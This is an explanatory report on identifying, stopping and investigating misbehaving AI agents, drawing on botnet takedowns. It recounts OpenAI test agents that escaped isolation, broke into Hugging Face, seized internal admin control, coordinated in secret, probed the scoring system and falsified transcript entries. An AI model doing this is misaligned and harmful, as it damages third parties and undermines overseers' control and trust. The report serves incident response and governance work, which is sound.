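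Four people told Reuters that people inside OpenAI who tried to investigate more widely had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI said claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation were false.

The researchers had also found attempts to tamper with the wiki itself. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called these a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. Reuters later described the posting on other sites as short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam. The choice of word affects who receives a warning. OpenAI told ITPro (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*) that it was prioritizing its review by the type and severity of the impact on third parties, and was also examining "spam-like activity". The owners of small wikis would therefore tend to come late in the queue.

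Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki. Reuters reported on September 9 that, according to Leitner, OpenAI had not been in touch. By then, DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. OpenAI could have found Leitner, since reporters did. But Reuters could not reach DseWiki's operator, and the owners of several other affected sites did not reply to its messages.

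Even a large organization can be slow to receive a warning, as another OpenAI case shows. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies largely on reporting by the *Guardian*, reports that an agent gained access to an Australian government system on June 18. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August and reported it on September 10 by emailing a public inbox that Services Australia checked once a day. The agency read the message on September 11, told Australia's cyber intelligence agency on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22.

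A security contact with staff on duty could have shortened the 12 days between OpenAI's email and the agency's first questions, but better contact details would have done little to shorten the 84 days before OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

### Proposed ways to identify agents

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, use the term "agent attribution" for working out which operator is responsible for an agent from an observed interaction. The evidence usually exists, but different parties hold it. The affected party sees what the agent did, while the company that hosts the model has logs linked to a customer's account. Hugging Face staff investigated the attack while OpenAI separately looked into odd activity in its own tests. The attacker's identity emerged only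 when the two investigations connected.

One proposed remedy is to give each agent a verifiable identifier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends pairing the identifier with a credential that lists what the agent may do, expires after a set time and cannot be transferred to another agent. Developers would build the system that issues credentials, and deployers would renew them whenever the agent or its model changed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a separate identifier for each running copy (instance) of an agent, so that investigators can tell otherwise identical agents apart. With these identifiers, DseWiki's moderator could have counted the agents instead of their names.

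A registry would link each agent's identifier to its deployer. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes also linking the identifier cryptographically to the agent's model version and configuration, and including it in every entry of the agent's activity log. After an incident, investigators would look up the agent, reconstruct what it did and assign responsibility to a human owner. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity layer in China in which a person proves their identity once and then registers a cryptographic key for each agent.

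Signed web requests would let a website check who sent a request. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys, publishes one on its own domain and keeps the other secret. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published key. Another visitor could not forge the signature without the secret key. At present, most automated visitors identify themselves, if at all, in a line of text that they can fill in however they like. Wikimedia has a policy on what that line should contain, as part of its effort to have traffic arrive with a documented origin, but a dishonest visitor can still copy somebody else's line.

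Cloud hosts could also check their customers' identities before renting them machines, much as banks do before opening accounts. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim of GovAI, a research organization, proposed in 2023 that the US government ensure that computing providers do this. They were concerned with the risks of highly capable models, but the identity records could also connect an agent's network address to a verified customer.

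Chocron and colleagues prefer a method that needs no advance registration. An authorized body, such as a police force or a website's abuse team, places a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, for example an invented reference code in a support message. The body records when the agent reads the message and asks model vendors to search their logs from around that time for the code. The vendor that finds it can identify the account and warn or suspend its owner.

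In their tests, vendors could recover every such code that reached the model. An agent may summarize a page before the model sees it, which can remove the code, so the researchers also tried markers based on meaning, such as a particular combination of topics and tone. A detector found 96.4 percent of these markers in conversations and falsely flagged 1.5 percent of unmarked ones. A vendor with 100,000 conversations in progress would get about 1,500 false matches. Stricter settings cut that to about 200, but the detector then found only 79 percent of the marked conversations. For a vendor of that size, a unique code is much more practical when the operator is not trying to hide.

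GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that the law require more reliable agent attribution. It notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Such a law could oblige developers to adopt a method of identifying agents, including during training and testing.

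### False names, privacy and open models

The proposals differ in how well they cope with false names. A valid signature shows that the sender holds the key published on a particular domain, so an impostor could not pose as OpenAI, but someone could register an anonymous domain and sign requests with its key. A registry that verifies people's identities or a host that checks its customers is harder to fool, though either could accept forged or borrowed documents. The log search does not depend on names, but an operator who knows how it works can try to defeat it. In one test of such an attempt, the share of marked conversations that the detector found fell from 96 to 19 percent.

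Honest operators may resist identification too. Gizmodo reports that after Wikipedia banned an AI agent, the man who ran it objected to editors' efforts to identify him. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* argues that individuals and small firms have a legitimate interest in not revealing their legal identity to every platform their agents visit. It proposes splitting the knowledge needed to identify an owner, so that an agent can be accountable while its operator stays anonymous in ordinary dealings. Cloud hosts already withhold customers' names from complainants in much the same way. The log search also protects privacy, because the vendor searches its own records and does not show unrelated conversations to whoever requested the search.

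Protecting owners' identities makes it harder for people with small losses to get help. A court or registry might reveal the owner of an agent that emptied a bank account, but would be less likely to do so over one missing stock order. A registry could help by forwarding complaints without revealing the owner's name, as a hosting provider can.

Most of these schemes don't cover open-weight models, because an operator can run one without registering it or signing its requests. Chocron and colleagues can trace an open-weight model if a company hosts it and keeps logs, but they exclude models that operators run on their own infrastructure. Identity checks by cloud hosts would still cover someone who rents machines to run a model, but not someone who runs it on a computer at home. A legal duty that applied only to frontier developers would cover neither. Websites could press operators to identify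 themselves by refusing unsigned requests, but a site like DseWiki, which welcomes edits from anyone, would become less open.

Agents built from several firms' parts are also hard to trace to everyone responsible, because a signature, customer record or registry entry normally leads to only one party. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that organizations decide in advance who is accountable for what, so that investigators do not have to find a single decisive actor afterwards. Linking agents to a model version, as in *Who Governs the Machine?*, would also help investigators see which component several misbehaving agents had in common.

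Few of these schemes have been seriously tested. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged that identity frameworks for agents were at an early stage and that it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale. It listed cost, integration with existing systems, and tampering among the obstacles.

Any of these remedies would also depend on the company's willingness to act. Microsoft could presumably have identified OpenAI as a customer without a new identity check. A log search would have worked only if OpenAI had answered honestly about its own agents, and Chocron and colleagues assume the vendor is honest. Signatures would have helped the wiki most, if OpenAI had applied them to agents in training and testing. The moderator could then have seen on June 2 whose agents they were and complained to OpenAI directly, but the complaint might still have reached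 a security team that regarded the posts as a research matter.

### Whom the supplier could reach

The supplier starts with more information than DseWiki's moderator had, because its order number identifies the retailer. The retailer can restore the order, look at the agent's trace and switch off its own copy. The supplier would learn nothing new from an identity check by the retailer's cloud host, or from a registry entry or signature that named only the deployer, because each would identify the same retailer. The log search would not help either, since the retailers run the model themselves and no vendor has logs of its use.

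The supplier could use its own server logs to find the tool provider. The cancellation came from the provider's server, so looking up the network address in the logs would give the name of the provider or its cloud host. The host could pass on a complaint.

The tool provider is probably the most useful firm for the supplier to contact. It handles cancellations for all 5,000 retailers, so it could notice that suppliers were disputing about 100 cancellations a day. It could not easily tell which ones were mistakes. If retailers wanted to cancel an order in 1 of every 100 tasks, its server would process 10,000 legitimate cancellations a day alongside the 100 unwanted ones. But it could prevent most of the harm by holding every cancellation until someone at the retailer confirmed it. Each retailer would review about two cancellations a day, which is a modest burden.

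The tool provider could not correct the model. To find the firm that tuned it, the supplier would need either the retailer's help or an identifier that included the model version. If suppliers attached such identifiers to their complaints, a response team could see that 100 apparently unrelated cancellations involved the same tuned model. Chocron and colleagues dismiss techniques that recognize a model from its responses, because they cannot distinguish one customer's account from another's. But they could be useful here, because the supplier already knows the customer and needs to identify the model.

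The tuning firm could then test its model for the failure and prepare a corrected version. But if the firm's only public contact were the one in its security.txt file, the supplier's message would go to people who expect vulnerability reports, and they might reply that no attack had occurred. The firm would do better to publish a separate contact for complaints about its agents' behavior.

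## Stopping an agent its owner will not or cannot stop

The supplier may reach the right company and still get no help. A retailer may prefer to keep its purchasing agent running, and the firm that tuned the model has no access to the retailers' copies. Security teams face a similar problem with botnets, networks of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. The owners usually don't know their computers are infected, and the criminal doesn't want to stop, so responders have to find someone else who can intervene.

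### The Conficker Working Group

In October 2008 Microsoft released a fix for a serious weakness in Windows. Four weeks later a worm called Conficker began exploiting it, and the worm went on to infect millions of computers that lacked the fix. According to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history written for the US Department of Homeland Security, an estimated 30 percent of Windows computers were still unfixed in January 2009.

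A computer infected with the Conficker worm had to find the server where the worm's author had left instructions. Earlier botnets used a few dozen fixed domain names, which defenders had learned to block. Conficker used a formula to generate a new list of 250 names every day. The author could run the same formula, register one name on the list and leave instructions there. Defenders had to block all 250 names each day.

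Researchers soon worked out the formula Conficker used to generate domain names, so they knew the names in advance. They could register the names before the worm's author did, but they could not use them to order the worm to delete itself, because it accepted only code with the author's cryptographic signature. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that one company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 names a day at its own expense. A security firm had tried the same method against another botnet, Srizbi, in 2008, but it ran short of money after about two weeks, and the criminals regained control.

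Domain registries could block names much more cheaply. A registry manages all the names with one ending, such as .com or .cn, and can stop anyone from registering a given name. Three companies managed the five endings that the first version of Conficker used. In February 2009 they met in Atlanta with Microsoft, researchers, the FBI and ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names. The registries agreed to block the worm's names, and ICANN waived its fees. The worm's second version had added three more endings, including China's .cn, and the Chinese authorities agreed to help. By February 12, when the Conficker Working Group announced itself, it had registered every name on the lists for the next ten days.

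The author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from April 1, spread across more than 110 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. Each registry controls only its own ending, so no single company or government could block the whole list. The group had less than three weeks to win over registries in more than 100 countries.

ICANN had never coordinated an emergency among so many registries, and some of its contact details were wrong. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Others wanted a court order before acting. Piscitello points out that even a day's delay can weaken a response when the list changes daily. The group could not compel anyone, but the great majority of registries cooperated.

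The blocking had to be almost perfect, because a computer with an older version tried all 250 names on its list, and a single missed name could reach nearly every such computer that was online. In March the group missed two or three names through human error, and the author used them to upgrade some computers to the new version. Each upgraded computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so one missed name would reach about 1 in 100 of them daily.

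The new version could also pass updates directly from one infected computer to another, without using a domain name. In April the author used this route to install a program that sold fake antivirus software.

The group did keep the author from regaining control of the millions of computers with older versions, and nobody used the botnet for a major attack. Its members credited the blocking, but The Rendon Group also reports suspicions that the author never tried very hard or that the publicity scared the author off.

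Cleaning the computers went much worse, and at least five million were still infected a year after the worm appeared. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million infections after six years. Several countries had set up national centers to help owners clean their machines, but the paper found that these centers had made no visible difference. Some internet providers may have decided that a botnet nobody controlled was not worth cleaning up.

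### Takedowns with court authority

Police can sometimes take over the servers that control a botnet. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries did this to Emotet, whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. According to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), Emotet used several hundred servers around the world. The police replaced the malware on some of these servers with their own file, which infected computers downloaded during a routine update. The file cut the computers' connection to the criminals but did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed. The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide, including more than 45,000 in the United States.

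The FBI's warrants for the American computers expired after a short time. The FBI reported in an affidavit (Justice Department, 2021) that about 2,000 of them had received the file by February 19 but thousands had not, so it applied for another warrant. In November, Emotet's operators began rebuilding the botnet with new servers (The Record, *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*, 2021).

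Hackers exploited weaknesses in Microsoft Exchange, which many organizations use to run their own email servers, and left behind small programs that let them return. Owners removed thousands of them, but hundreds remained at the end of March 2021. In April, the Justice Department (2021) announced that a court had allowed the FBI to send each remaining program a command that made the server delete it.

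The FBI did this without first telling the servers' owners, which Alston & Bird's *U.S. Takes Unprecedented Action to Disrupt State-Sponsored Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange* describes as a novel approach. Afterwards it emailed the owners it could identify and asked internet providers to notify the others. The owners still had to fix the weaknesses in Exchange and look for other malware, because the FBI had done neither.

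These operations took broadly the same steps. Responders looked for a chokepoint, a service that many infected computers depended on and that a few parties could close. They worked out who controlled it and obtained legal authority, through warrants in the 2021 cases and mostly through the registries' consent in the Conficker case. Where several parties had to act, they coordinated their timing so that the criminals could not move elsewhere. Finally, they told the owners what had happened, in Emotet's case by sending information through response teams worldwide.

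Some botnets have no central server to shut down. Mozi, which infects routers and other household devices, spreads directly from device to device. In late 2023 someone, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update intended to shut it down. Nearly two years later, *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still counted an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day.

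### Chokepoints for agents

Conficker did limited harm while it waited for instructions. The purchasing agent, however, can cancel orders without a message from a controller, because the cause may lie in the model each retailer has already downloaded. Cutting the agent off from the model's developer would therefore not stop the cancellations. Responders would have to block something the agent needs to act.

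The table lists the main possibilities. The times are rough estimates for someone who has already decided to act.

| Chokepoint | Who can close it | How fast | Harmless activity that also stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The company hosting the model; for a downloaded model, only whoever runs the copy | Minutes | All other work by the blocked account, or by every customer if the company withdraws the model |
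| Credentials | The deployer, or the service that issued them | Minutes, once someone knows which credentials the agent uses | The agent's other tasks on that service, and staff work if people share the login |
| Tool servers | The tool provider | Minutes to block a function, longer to add a safeguard | Other customers' use of the same function |
| Hosting | The cloud host, or the owner of the machine | Minutes to switch off a machine, often days to investigate a complaint | Everything else on the machine, such as a shop's website |
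| Payment | A bank, card company or payment processor | Hours to days | Other purchases from the same account |
| Sites the agent visits | Each site's operator | Minutes for one site, weeks for hundreds | Visits by other people and programs that the block catches |

An agent that uses a model hosted by a company has to send a request to the company's servers each time it needs the model to decide what to do next. The company can refuse these requests, and the agent stops unless it can use another model. Its operator may be able to supply one quickly. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, for instance, already switched between several companies' models.

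A downloaded model sends no such requests to its developer. The developer can remove the model from download sites, but this doesn't affect existing copies, and anyone who has one may be able to upload it again. The developer might also sue deployers for breaking the model's license, but lawsuits against 5,000 retailers would take far too long.

The copies do not communicate with one another, so stopping one does not affect the others. But they share a tool server, which makes the tool provider the best place to intervene.

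How much the provider has to stop depends on how finely it can control permissions. If each agent's credentials allow everything or nothing, the provider can stop the cancellations only by stopping new orders too. With separate permissions for ordering and cancelling, it could block cancellations and let the agents keep ordering stock. The AI and security leaders surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission frameworks for agents third among AI security priorities.

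When OpenAI's agents posted on DseWiki, nearly all the edits came from Microsoft's cloud. As the host, Microsoft could presumably have suspended the machines involved, but it would have been reluctant to interrupt a customer's work over a complaint about spam. The wiki's operator could easily have stopped the posts by making the dormant site read-only, but that would not have protected the other sites that the agents used.

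Blocking payments would do little to stop the purchasing agent, which can cancel orders without paying anyone. It could work better against agents like those of Spore.fun, which pay their own running costs. If such an agent lost access to its money, its host would eventually stop serving it. However, an agent that pays in cryptocurrency may not depend on a bank that could freeze its account.

### The cost of stopping harmless work

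The Conficker group sometimes blocked legitimate websites because the worm's formula produced names that someone already owned. The Conficker group restored these sites promptly, and the Rendon Group found few complaints from owners. The worm was also due to contact a domain belonging to Southwest Airlines on March 13, and millions of requests could have slowed or disabled the airline's website. Southwest redirected the domain's traffic to one of the Conficker group's servers in advance.

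Mistakes were rare in Conficker's case because most of the domain names on the list had no legitimate use. But switching off every copy of the purchasing agent would stop 9,999 harmless tasks for each unwanted cancellation it prevented.

Suppose each unwanted cancellation costs the supplier $500, for a total of $50,000 a day. If the retailers' staff took over the agents' million daily tasks, at five minutes per task, they would need about 83,000 hours a day. At $20 an hour, this would cost roughly $1.7 million. If the tool provider instead held cancellations for confirmation, staff would have to check about 10,100 a day, which would cost about $3,400 at a minute each.

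On these figures, a confirmation step would be well worth adding, but a shutdown would do more harm than good. The answer would be different if the agents were cancelling oxygen deliveries to hospitals and the provider needed a week to add that step. The provider could then block all cancellations immediately and let staff handle urgent ones by phone.

A complaint may also be false. A retailer could accuse a competitor's agent of misbehaving, or someone could imitate an agent to get it blocked. Whoever can block the agent should look for independent evidence, such as similar complaints from several suppliers. When the harm could be severe, they may have to restrict the agent briefly before they finish checking.

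### Who may order a shutdown

National response teams can usually only advise, so the authority to stop an agent has to come from elsewhere. For Emotet, the FBI used a federal rule that lets courts issue warrants for remote searches when a computer crime has damaged machines in at least five federal court districts. That rule would probably not apply to the purchasing agent, because the retailers installed it themselves and nobody broke into their computers. A self-spreading agent like the one Guan and colleagues demonstrated in June 2026 would break into other people's machines, which is much closer to the cases where courts already grant these warrants.

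A supplier could instead ask a civil court to order a retailer or the tool provider to stop the cancellations. A judge would normally want to hear both sides first, and if that took two weeks, the agents would cancel another 1,400 orders. An official with emergency powers, like those in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, could act faster but might stop more harmless work by mistake.

The tool provider can change its own service without a court's permission if its contracts allow it. This gives private companies a lot of power over their customers. The Rendon Group acknowledges that people might question the Conficker group's authority to take down websites without regulatory oversight, but considers the practice essential to containing the worm. Its account relies heavily on interviews with the Conficker group's members, who had reason to see their work as essential.

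Piscitello quotes a security expert who warned that people would be less forgiving of mistakes the second time responders bent the rules. After Conficker, ICANN created a formal process for some registries to request a temporary exemption from their contracts to deal with a security threat. Tool providers and cloud hosts could similarly agree with their customers in advance on what evidence would justify a restriction, how long it could last and who would review it.

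Retailers would also need a way to appeal. The Conficker group reviewed complaints about its own decisions, which was quick but not independent. For agents, it would be better if the tool provider told each retailer what it had restricted and why, and someone who had not made the decision heard any appeal. The restriction could also end after a few days unless the provider justified an extension, much as the FBI had to apply for a new Emotet warrant. However, a harmful agent could then resume work if the reviewer was slow.

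National borders make it harder to stop an agent without its owner's help. Sekoia, a French security company, found that it could order PlugX, a piece of spying malware, to delete itself from infected computers. According to The Record, Sekoia's researchers worried about the legal consequences of doing this on a large scale, so they left the decision to each country's authorities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries requested data on infected networks, 22 expressed interest in removing the malware and 10 went ahead.

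In Emotet's case, foreign police, not the FBI, replaced the files on servers in their own countries. TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* quotes a security company as saying that the US affidavit carefully drew this distinction. Sending code to other people's computers through a botnet raises legal problems, even when done with good intentions.

If the retailers' agents shared a tool server in Ireland, an Irish court could order its provider to hold cancellations from retailers in every country, without anyone needing access to the retailers' computers. But the order could restrict the agent of a retailer in Brazil that had never dealt with the court, so the retailer should be able to appeal to the provider without hiring an Irish lawyer.

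Many governments are not prepared for such cases. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks, limiting permissions and controlling deployment.

### Leaving the decision with deployers

Deployers have a strong claim to decide for themselves whether to stop their agents. A retailer knows which deliveries depend on its agent and whether its staff could take over, and it can switch off its own copy in minutes without a court order. It also bears much of the loss from a mistaken shutdown. The World Internet Conference recommends dividing responsibilities according to each party's actual control over models, permissions and applications, its access to information and its ability to respond. By that standard, each retailer should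 decide whether to stop its own copy.

However, the supplier suffers most of the harm from leaving the agent on. There is also reason to doubt that owners will act, since many owners of computers vulnerable to Conficker did not install a free fix or clean their machines even years later. The comparison is imperfect because many of them did not know about the infection, whereas someone could notify the retailers directly. But a retailer that knows about the problem may still accept one bad cancellation every 50 days in return for 10,000 completed tasks.

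In response to small losses like these, the tool provider should be allowed to require confirmation for cancellations, because the retailer keeps its agent and still decides which orders to cancel. The confirmation step would need to stay in place until the tuning firm had corrected the model and the retailers had installed the new version. Losses this small do not justify letting outsiders switch off a retailer's agent, but courts or regulators should be able to order a full shutdown when the harm is severe and no narrower measure would work in time.

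## Evidence and investigation across organizations

A confirmation step at the tool provider would protect suppliers for a while, but the tuning firm can't fix its model until someone finds out why the agent cancels orders. Several companies hold parts of the evidence, and much of it will disappear unless they decided in advance to keep it.

### Investigating a break-in

Suppose an intruder copies customer files from a bank's server. Investigators first save the data that would be lost soonest, such as the contents of the server's working memory, which a restart would erase. They then copy its disks and collect login records, network logs and alerts from security software. They compute a digital fingerprint of each copy so that anyone can later check whether it has been altered, and they record who has handled it. Finally, they put the events from all these sources in chronological order,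 correcting for differences between the machines' clocks.

The timeline might show that someone logged in with an employee's password at 2:10 a.m., installed a program at 2:14 and sent three gigabytes to a foreign address at 2:40. The bank needs to know how the intruder got in, what they took and whether they still have a way back in. It can usually learn this without knowing what the intruder was thinking.

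### What a trace adds

The same methods would reveal little about the purchasing agent, because the records would look the same if the retailer had wanted to cancel the order. The retailer's computer shows no sign of an intruder, and the tool server's log records only that the retailer's agent cancelled the order at 10:32 with valid credentials.

Several explanations are possible. An employee may have given an ambiguous instruction, or someone may have planted an instruction in an invoice. The agent's memory, which keeps notes between tasks, may contain a false note that the supplier has closed. Another agent that tracks stock may have passed on a mistaken request. Or the tuned model may occasionally cancel orders even when its inputs are normal.

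To tell these apart, investigators need everything the model could read when it made the decision, including its instructions, the invoice and its saved notes. They also need to know what the agent had permission to do, who or what gave it the task, and which versions of the model, framework and tools it used.

A complete trace also lets investigators experiment. They can give the same version of the model the same inputs 100 times. If it cancels the order in 60 of those runs, they can remove the invoice and repeat the test. If the cancellations stop, something in the invoice triggers them. Without a trace, investigators might need the 30,000 trial tasks mentioned earlier to see the failure once.

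The agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence because a model's stated reasons do not always match what produced its action. If the reasoning gives a reason for the cancellation, investigators should treat it as a hypothesis to test.

### Two lists of what to record

Pustozerova and colleagues drew up a list of what to record when an attacker has compromised an agent. Two editors compiled it with input from 23 experts in universities and industry. Its 17 elements cover three subjects:

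- **The agent's path through the task:** its messages, reasoning and autonomy, the data it read or changed, and where that data came from.
- **Its capabilities:** its tools, identity, login tokens and effects on the operating system, the limits of what it was meant to trust, and the chain of delegation back to whoever started the task.
- **Its connections to other agents:** how they were organized, which protocols they used and what messages they exchanged.

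For autonomy, tools and the organization of agents, the list includes both what the design allowed and what happened. For example, a retailer's design documents might require a person to approve every large order. If the person approved everything without reading it, the agent was in practice working alone, and investigators could not learn this from those documents.

An earlier framework, *Incident analysis for AI agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), is organized around the causes of incidents, which may lie in the system (such as its training data), the context (such as a misleading web page) or the agent's cognition (such as misunderstanding a request). It then identifies the records that could show which causes were involved, including activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. It also separates what an incident report should contain from what companies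 should keep in case investigators ask for it.

Pustozerova and colleagues describe the Ezell framework as focused on non-security incidents, although its contextual causes include planted instructions. They add records of memory reads and writes, which can reveal tampering, and of delegation and trust boundaries, which can show where a breach began. They also add information about how multiple agents are organized and the messages they exchange, which can reveal failures that arise only when agents interact.

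These additions are useful even when there is no attacker. A false note in the purchasing agent's memory could cause cancellations whether a criminal planted it or the agent wrote it by mistake. Investigators don't know at first which kind of incident they have, so it makes sense for companies to keep the records on the longer list in every case and use the Ezell framework to help interpret them.

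The longer list is still preliminary. The experts did not settle which elements should be mandatory, or how much activity before and after an incident a company should log. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but it does not specifically require records of tool calls, memory changes or delegation. Its high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and an agent that orders stock for shops would probably not count as high-risk.

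### Who holds the evidence

In the purchasing example, an investigator would have to approach most of the companies in the chain.

| Evidence | What it could show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and messages | Whether staff asked for the cancellation | The retailer |
| Reasoning | What reason the agent gave | The retailer, because it runs the model itself |
| Memory and documents the agent read | Whether a false note or planted instruction misled it | The retailer, and whoever supplied the documents |
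| Tool calls and responses | Whether the agent requested the cancellation or the server misread a different request | The retailer and the tool provider |
| Permissions, identity and login tokens | Whether the agent acted within its authority | The retailer and the tool provider |
| Delegation and messages between agents | Whether another agent made the request | The deployer of each agent |
| Operating system and network activity | Whether an intruder was involved | The retailer and its cloud host |
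| Versions of each part | What the failing copies have in common | The retailer, the tuning firm, the framework maintainer and the tool provider |
| Training data and test results | Whether the tuning introduced the failure | The tuning firm and the original developer |

The retailer holds the most evidence because it runs an open-weight model. If a developer hosted the model, that developer would hold the full reasoning and the retailer might see only a summary. Investigators would also have to match records from different companies, which is easier if each record includes the order number.

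Some evidence lies outside the chain. A web page that misled an agent may change before anyone investigates, so Rune Kvist-Dattani and Rajiv Dattani, co-founders of the company AIUC, recommend in an SC Media commentary that companies save copies of the outside pages and files their agents encounter. They also recommend keeping records of earlier tests or warnings about the behavior, which could show why the safeguards failed.

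### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Investigators had far more evidence than they would have in most agent incidents, but it took two companies to establish whose agents they were.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, nobody connected the separate alerts while the attack was running. The company closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines, hired outside specialists and informed the police. It could tell from the pattern of activity that the attacker was an autonomous agent system, but did not know which model the system used.

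Hugging Face eventually reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions from July 9 to July 13. According to its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), much of this evidence came from another organization's machine. The agents had taken over a test environment belonging to a cloud provider's customer and used it as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from there while fighting the intrusion and matched them to its own. An affected party would not normally have access to an attacker's logs.

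Hugging Face then tried to analyze the logs with commercial AI models. The logs contained real attack commands, and the models' safety restrictions blocked many of the requests because the models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

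Hugging Face says AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It advises other companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves, and says it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Developers of hosted models could instead verify response teams in advance and relax those measures for them. This would help smaller organizations that cannot run a large model, but a criminal who passed the check would benefit too.

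Meanwhile, OpenAI had been receiving warnings for weeks. Its monitoring system raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI reports that on-call staff advised them they didn't need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. They took that system offline and preserved its storage. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages agents were exchanging, and the tests resumed on July 7.

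On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Another internal alert came on July 19. The next day, OpenAI's responders examined files that agents had left on an outside service and found Hugging Face credentials among them.

They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after finding that an attacker had taken them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI server name and the same outside account. These matches connected the two cases a week after the intrusion ended, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21.

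Once OpenAI had the files, the companies made the connection within a day. Most of the delay came earlier, when OpenAI had signs of serious trouble but had not yet worked out that its agents were attacking anyone outside the company. Better evidence sharing between companies would not have helped much during that period, because OpenAI did not know it had evidence to share.

### The METR and Redwood Research inquiry

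OpenAI then let in outside investigators. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents coordinated the work of others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

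Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that they attacked to steal the test's solutions, but METR concluded from their reasoning that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. Hugging Face could not have discovered this false belief from its own logs. The agents' motive matters for prevention because hiding the solutions more carefully would not have removed their main reason for attacking.

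The investigators had limited access. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behavior, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had investigated. They also did not cover agents' messages from May or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI also selected the data. It first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR checked how complete the transcripts were by taking 100 random messages and looking for the action that produced each one. It estimated that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, and a record of slightly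 more than 90 percent of agents' activity on the message board.

The investigators could not run the research model that powered about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant the investigators could not test an explanation by replaying events with the same model.

METR estimates that more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases it found were obvious, small-scale tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. This is a good reason to compare an agent's trace with records the agent cannot change, such as a tool provider's log.

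The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 percent of the attacking agents. The investigators' agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third failed to make clear that an action it described was deceptive. METR couldn't rule out that some of the agents doing the analysis had lied.

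Automated analysis was nevertheless the only practical way to examine so much material in six days. It used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators initially ran into safety restrictions like those that had blocked Hugging Face, but OpenAI could switch them off.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from cases it notes. Readers cannot check this because the full transcripts are not public. Simon, who had to rely on published accounts, treats them as partial evidence that could be biased in either direction.

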